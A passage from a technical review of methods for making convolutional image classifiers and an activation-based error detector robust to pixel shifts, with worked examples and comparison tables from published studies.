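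Learned invariance can look much better when it is measured by an average. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests whether DINOv2's features still identify the object at each pixel after a cyclic shift. Once the features had been moved back into place, a simple classifier's overlap with the correct regions was 0.760, compared with 0.762 without the shift. The paper suggests that a classifier trained on enough images learns to ignore the position signals in the features. This is consistent with the retrieval result for DINOv2, because small changes in the features can change which image is nearest without changing which object the features indicate.

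Training on some shifts can also make a network tolerate the distances between them. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) describes models that match images with text, trained further on panoramas shifted cyclically by multiples of 32 pixels, from 0 to 992. Shifting a full panorama this way is the same as turning the viewer, and it creates no seam. At seven other distances between 110 and 710 pixels, the typical change in the matching score stayed within the chosen limit. All seven lie inside the trained range, so the result does not show what happens beyond it.

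No one appears to have published measurements of how sensitive the leading commercial models released in 2026 are to small shifts. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are for older systems, and newer ones may be more or less stable.

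## Building tolerance to shifts into the network or the detector

Invariance learned from data may fail on unfamiliar images, so several groups have tried to build it into the network. Most of them target aliasing. The flatten-and-dense head also breaks invariance, and most networks need both problems fixed before their output can be exactly invariant. The groups measured labels and features but not surprise scores, so we can only infer how these changes affect CPL.

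### Blurring before subsampling

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Richard Zhang puts a blur between the maximum and the subsampling in max pooling. For the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, treated as a loop, the maximum over windows of width 2 gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The blur then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, and the layer keeps every second result.

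| Row | Kept without blur | Sum | Kept with blur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 3 |
| Shifted by one | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 | 3 |

The two sums are now equal, so global average pooling at this point would give the same result for both rows. Blurring does not guarantee invariance, though, because the individual values still differ by 0.25 and a later ReLU can enlarge that difference.

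Zhang replaces a stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution, followed by ReLU, a blur and subsampling. On CIFAR-10, he trained a VGG network without shifted images and compared its labels for pairs of random cyclic shifts of the same picture. The labels agreed 88.1% of the time without blurring and 98.1% with a blur seven pixels wide. Accuracy on shifted images rose from 87.4% to 93.0%. When training included shifted images, the blur raised agreement from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. The widest blur added about 12% to the running time.

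The gain was smaller on ImageNet with crop shifts. A five-pixel blur raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. One reason may be that Zhang left the network's first strided convolution unblurred, because running it at full resolution would take too much computation.

He also let training adjust the blur filter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy held, but the five-pixel filter's consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct labels but doesn't directly reward a filter that keeps them stable.

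Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on blurred ImageNet networks. When they shrank photographs and placed them on a larger background, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label about 15% of the time. For ordinary crops of atypical photographs, the rate reached 20%.

### Choosing the grid from the content

A layer with stride 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and ordinary networks always keep the even ones. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduces adaptive polyphase sampling, in which the layer keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. The table counts positions from zero.

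| Shift | Row | Even positions | Odd positions | Adaptive layer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 6 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 1 2 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 6 2 0 0 0 | 0 1 2 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 6 2 0 0 | 0 0 6 0 | 0 1 2 0 | 0 0 6 0 |

An ordinary layer would keep values that sum to 6, 3 and 6. The adaptive layer always keeps the 6, because a one-pixel shift just moves it from one set to the other. The layer still discards the 1 and the 2, so aliasing remains, but it affects every shifted copy in the same way. ReLU cannot reintroduce a difference between the copies, since their kept values are identical.

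In two dimensions, the layer chooses among four grids and uses the same one for all its feature maps. The guarantee covers cyclic shifts by whole pixels in a network with circular padding and global average pooling, and it holds even before training. The only exceptions are ties between grids, which affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet images in any of the networks tested.

Chaman and Dokmanić did not train ResNet-18 on shifted images before testing it. The blank-fill column shows results for networks with ordinary zero padding, on images shifted by up to three pixels.

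| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 consistency, cyclic | CIFAR-10 consistency, blank fill | ImageNet consistency, cyclic | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Five-pixel blur | 98.2% | 95.1% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 67.1% |
| Adaptive with blur | 100% | 96.3% | 99.98% | 67.5% |

With blank fill and zero padding, adaptive sampling was no more consistent than blurring, and the combination did slightly better than either.

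The advantage of a geometric guarantee is clearest for unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one that used blurring. The adaptive networks stayed at 100%. All of these networks, including the perfectly consistent adaptive ones, misclassified more than half of the upside-down pictures.

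*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out that a network that always outputs zero is also perfectly invariant. The paper's method therefore learns from the training data how to choose a grid. This raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1%, with consistency still at 100%, according to a table that Shifman and Weiss compiled from published results.

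Adaptive sampling does not make a flatten-and-dense head shift-invariant, because the sampled output can still move, and a dense unit would then apply different weights to the moved values. In the example, the output stays in place after a one-pixel shift and moves one cell after a two-pixel shift. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that how far the output moves depends on which grid the layer chooses.

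Gaussian-Hermite sampling, which Singh and colleagues proposed in March 2026, removes this movement too. It finds the largest value in the feature map and measures all positions from there. In the example, the row becomes 6 2 0 0 0 0 0 1 at shifts of zero, one and two. The layer then writes the recentred map as a weighted sum of smooth waves that fade away from the centre like a bell curve. It rebuilds a smaller map from the broadest waves, which also removes fine detail. The output does not move, so even a dense head receives the same input.

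Singh and colleagues prove this for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. On one test image, a shift changed the output of a single layer by 2.77 with max pooling, 0.70 with blurring, 0.48 with adaptive sampling and 0.00 with their method. On CIFAR-10, their method gave 100% consistency, and ResNet-18 reached 95.5% accuracy with it, compared with 94.5% with adaptive sampling.

The accuracy comparison needs some caution. Singh and colleagues describe their figures for the competing methods as averages of ten runs with a three-pixel blur. But all twelve match, to two decimal places, the figures that Chaman and Dokmanić had already published for ordinary networks and for a five-pixel blur. If the figures are the published ones, differences in training could account for a one-point lead.

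Both content-based methods are slower than ordinary pooling. Singh and colleagues timed a single layer at 0.27 milliseconds for max pooling, 0.41 for blurring, 2.56 for adaptive sampling and 2.71 for their own method. The effect on a whole network's running time would be smaller, because convolutions take up most of that time.

### Alias-free activations, or no subsampling

Choosing a grid by content works only for whole-pixel shifts, but a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, therefore remove aliasing itself, including the part that ReLU causes. ReLU puts a sharp corner wherever its input crosses zero, and a corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies. A polynomial adds only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency:

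cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t).

Their activation function is a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that each channel learns in training. The layer applies it in four steps:

1. Resample the feature map on a grid that is finer by a factor of at least 1.5.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original grid's limit.
4. Return to the original grid.

A factor of 1.5 is enough because the aliasing affects only frequencies that the third step removes. If the original limit is 1, squaring creates frequencies up to 2, but the finer grid can represent only those up to 1.5. A frequency f between 1.5 and 2 therefore shows up as 3 − f, which lies between 1 and 1.5, and the third step removes everything in that range.

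Michaeli and colleagues built this into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with circular padding, ideal low-pass filters and global average pooling. They also had to change its normalisation, which rescales each pixel separately and so creates new frequencies. Their version rescales the whole layer at once, which slightly lowers accuracy. The resulting network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by any fraction of a pixel if the software interpolates with the ideal kernel from sampling theory. The guarantee doesn't cover linear interpolation. Shifman and Weiss's table lists the network's ImageNet accuracy as 82.1% and its consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts as 100%.

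A network without subsampling, such as the one that Azulay and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10, needs none of these devices but takes far more computation to run. Zhang estimates that a VGG network that keeps every position would need 4 times as much computation in its second block of layers, and 16, 64 and 256 times as much in the next three.

Without subsampling, the computation might still be manageable for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The final maps in Marhaba's LeNet variant would have 784 positions instead of 49. But if the network kept its dense head, the head's first layer would grow from 3.2 million weights to 51 million and would still respond to position. Removing subsampling is therefore useful only together with global average pooling.

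### Replacing the flattened head

In VGG-16 tests published in April 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced the flatten-and-dense head with global average pooling. This removed about a third of the accuracy loss under shifts, but aliasing remained.

Another version, called Multi, passes pooled values from several depths to the classifier and leaves out the flattened ones. It had the smallest average drop in accuracy, 0.05 compared with 0.09 for the original, but its mean accuracy was 63.6%, about the same as the original's. The paper's abstract pairs this drop with the simpler version's accuracy of 66.4%, but no single network achieved both. In both versions, the standard deviation of accuracy across shifts fell from 0.04 to less than 0.02.

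This repair shrinks the whole network to about 15 million weights, compared with about 138 million in the standard VGG-16. The accuracy figures come from shifts in which pixels pushed off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge.

On MNIST digits, the remaining aliasing appeared as regular bands of lower accuracy. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, Multi lost at most about 4 percentage points at any shift, while the original lost nearly all its accuracy at some shifts. On this task, the head therefore caused far more of the loss than aliasing did.

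### Why cyclic guarantees stop at the frame

Every exact guarantee for a subsampled network in this section assumes a circular shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the opposite side. This assumption fails when content leaves the frame and different content enters, and the effect can extend beyond the border.

In the earlier example, adaptive sampling turned the row 0 1 6 2 0 0 0 0 into 0 6 0 0, both before and after a cyclic shift of one pixel. Suppose the same shift instead brings a bright pixel into view, giving 7 0 1 6 2 0 0 0. The even positions now hold 7 1 2 0, whose sum of squares is 54, and the odd positions hold 0 6 0 0, whose sum of squares is 36. The layer switches to the even positions because their sum is larger. It keeps the new 7 but loses the 6, so one pixel at the edge has changed how the layer samples the object. Gaussian-Hermite sampling has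 a similar weakness, because the 7 would become the new centre of the map.

No useful classifier can be exactly invariant to crop shifts in every scene. If a photograph of a shirt is next to one of a shoe, each 224 pixels wide, a crop window can slide from the first to the second in 224 one-pixel steps. If none of those steps changed the network's output, both photographs would get the same output. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so the network would give every picture the same output.

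Whether a cyclic guarantee helps in practice therefore depends on the blank margin around the object. If an MNIST digit has a black border four pixels wide, shifting it three pixels with black fill produces the same image as a cyclic shift, so the guarantee applies. Fashion-MNIST garments have no such margin along their longer side, so the guarantee does not apply to a diagonal shift with blank fill.

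### Selecting a crop before the network runs

Shifman and Weiss propose a method for handling realistic crop shifts without changing the network. Their program scores every smaller crop inside the image and passes one to the network, normally the one with the highest score. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop. If the image moves by one pixel, most of the same crops are still available, so the program usually selects the same one and the network receives exactly the same input.

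The selected crop does not have to be centred on the object. One of the scoring rules multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random weights and keeps the remainder after a division. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions that are brighter or darker than their surroundings.

The method has a provable lower bound. Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide, and shifts can be as large as D pixels in each direction. If every crop is equally likely to have the highest score, the chance that no allowed shift changes the selected crop is at least

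((n − k + 1 − 2D) / (n − k + 1 + 2D))².

The numerator is the number of crop positions that all shifted versions share, and the denominator is the number that occur in any of them. With n = 224, k = 140 and D = 1, the bound is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it falls to 42%.

Shifman and Weiss tested the method on 1,000 photographs. The table gives the share of photographs whose label, or nearest stored image, stayed the same under every crop shift up to the stated size. Crop selection used the Mexican-hat filter, and the alias-free network is from Michaeli and colleagues.

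| Network | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Nearest image, 1 pixel | Nearest image, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% | 55.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T with crop selection | 72.9% | 97.9% | 83.0% | 94.3% | 58.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 63.1% |

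With crop selection, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest image for 4.9% of the photographs. This result is the basis for Shifman and Weiss's claim that the method reduces successful fooling to below 5%. Labels changed even less often. Shifman and Weiss put the loss in accuracy at about 1%, but the table shows losses of 1.7 points for DINOv2 and 5.4 for ConvNeXt-T. The loss is understandable, because a crop of 140 by 140 pixels discards 61% of the image.

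When the crop shifted by nine pixels, the alias-free network kept the same predicted label more often than ConvNeXt-T with crop selection, and it was also more accurate. Its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, so removing aliasing evidently also helps with larger crop shifts, which the guarantee does not cover.

Crop selection would do little for the clothing images. A 20-by-20-pixel crop can take only nine positions in each direction within a 28-by-28 picture. For a single shift of three pixels both horizontally and vertically, the corresponding bound is (6/12)², or 25%. Most of the crops would also cut into the garment. The method needs a margin around the object or a picture much larger than the shift.

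### What the surprise curve should look like

The table shows how each change to the network should affect CPL as a cyclic shift grows, inferred from how the layers work. It assumes whole-pixel shifts, circular padding, a total subsampling factor of 4 in the networks that subsample, and histograms fitted to unshifted images. With global average pooling, CPL would use the pooled values. Marhaba measured a steep rise for unmodified networks with a dense head, but those shifts probably also removed image content.

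| Change to the network | With a flatten-and-dense head | With global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | steep rise | back to the starting level every four pixels, higher in between |
| Blur before subsampling | steep rise, with less effect of misalignment | small rise between multiples of four |
| Grid chosen from the content | rise in steps as the map moves from cell to cell | flat |
| Polynomial activations | smooth rise | flat, including for fractions of a pixel |
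| No subsampling | rise with every pixel | flat |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | flat | flat |

The left column suggests that most remedies for aliasing would barely lower the surprise scores of Marhaba's networks, because the dense head would still respond to position. Changing the head should lower the scores more, even if aliasing remains.

A flat curve can still lie above the threshold. For example, a shirt with an unusual print that scores above the threshold in its original position would stay above it after any cyclic shift.

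With crop selection, a single image's CPL stays exactly the same as long as the program selects the same crop, and may jump when it selects another. Across many images, the share flagged should rise gradually as more of them switch crops.

A network with a flat cyclic curve could also help separate the causes of surprise. Movement alone would not affect CPL in that network, so if someone shifted the clothing images with blank fill, any rise in CPL would have to come from missing content or the blank strip.

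### Refitting the detector on shifted images

Another option is to keep the classifier unchanged and change what the detector treats as normal. For example, CPL's histograms could include the activations of training images at every shift of up to three pixels, and a new threshold could be computed from the same images. This requires more passes through the network but no retraining.

In the earlier example, 50 units move from a bin with probability 0.38 to one with probability 0.02 when the image shifts. If the histograms are refitted on a set of images of which half are shifted, and the shifted images have the opposite pattern, with 0.02 in the first bin and 0.38 in the second, both bins get a probability of 0.20. Before refitting, these units add 48 to the score of an ordinary image and 196 to that of a shifted one. After refitting, they add 80 to both.

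The same change weakens the detector for other images. If a photograph of a bicycle puts the 50 units into the second bin, they add 80 instead of 196, and the photograph no longer stands out from the clothing images on those units. The detector would have to rely on units that respond to bicycles but not to shifts.

Marhaba's results can be used to estimate how refitting the histograms would affect errors. The estimate assumes that refitting lowers the share of shifted images flagged to 4.3%, the rate for ordinary test images, and that right and wrong answers are flagged equally often. The second assumption roughly matches how the original score behaves after a three-pixel shift. The table gives percentages of all shifted images, with measured values for the original histograms and estimates for the refitted ones.

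| Shift in pixels, each way | Histograms | Correct answers flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 1 | refitted | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | original | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| 3 | refitted | 1.9 | 53.5 |

At one pixel, refitting would nearly halve the false alarms. It would save 5.0 checks per 100 images but miss 1.6 more errors, which is worthwhile if a missed error is less than about three times as bad as an extra check. At three pixels, the false alarms almost disappear, but the detector also misses most of the classifier's errors. A better score could not help much, because the classifier gets 55.9% of these images wrong. A detector that flags only 4.3% of the images must miss misclassified images that make up at least 51.6% of the total.

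CPL normally builds its histograms only from training images that the network classifies correctly. Applying this rule to the new histograms would exclude more than half of the copies shifted by three pixels, but it might help the score separate right answers from wrong ones. Including every copy would make the detector accept activations that often accompany errors.

Even with this rule, the classes could overlap more. Marhaba's networks often misclassify shifted T-shirts as dresses or shirts. If a T-shirt were classified as a dress, the monitor would compare its activations with the dress histograms, which would be wider because they include shifted dresses. The activations could then look normal for a dress, and the monitor would miss the error.

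Refitting therefore makes most sense over the range of shifts where the classifier is known to be accurate. If retraining or a new architecture extends that range, the classifier's units will respond differently, so the detector will need new histograms anyway. A monitor meant to detect a slipped camera should keep the original histograms, because refitting removes the signal it depends on.
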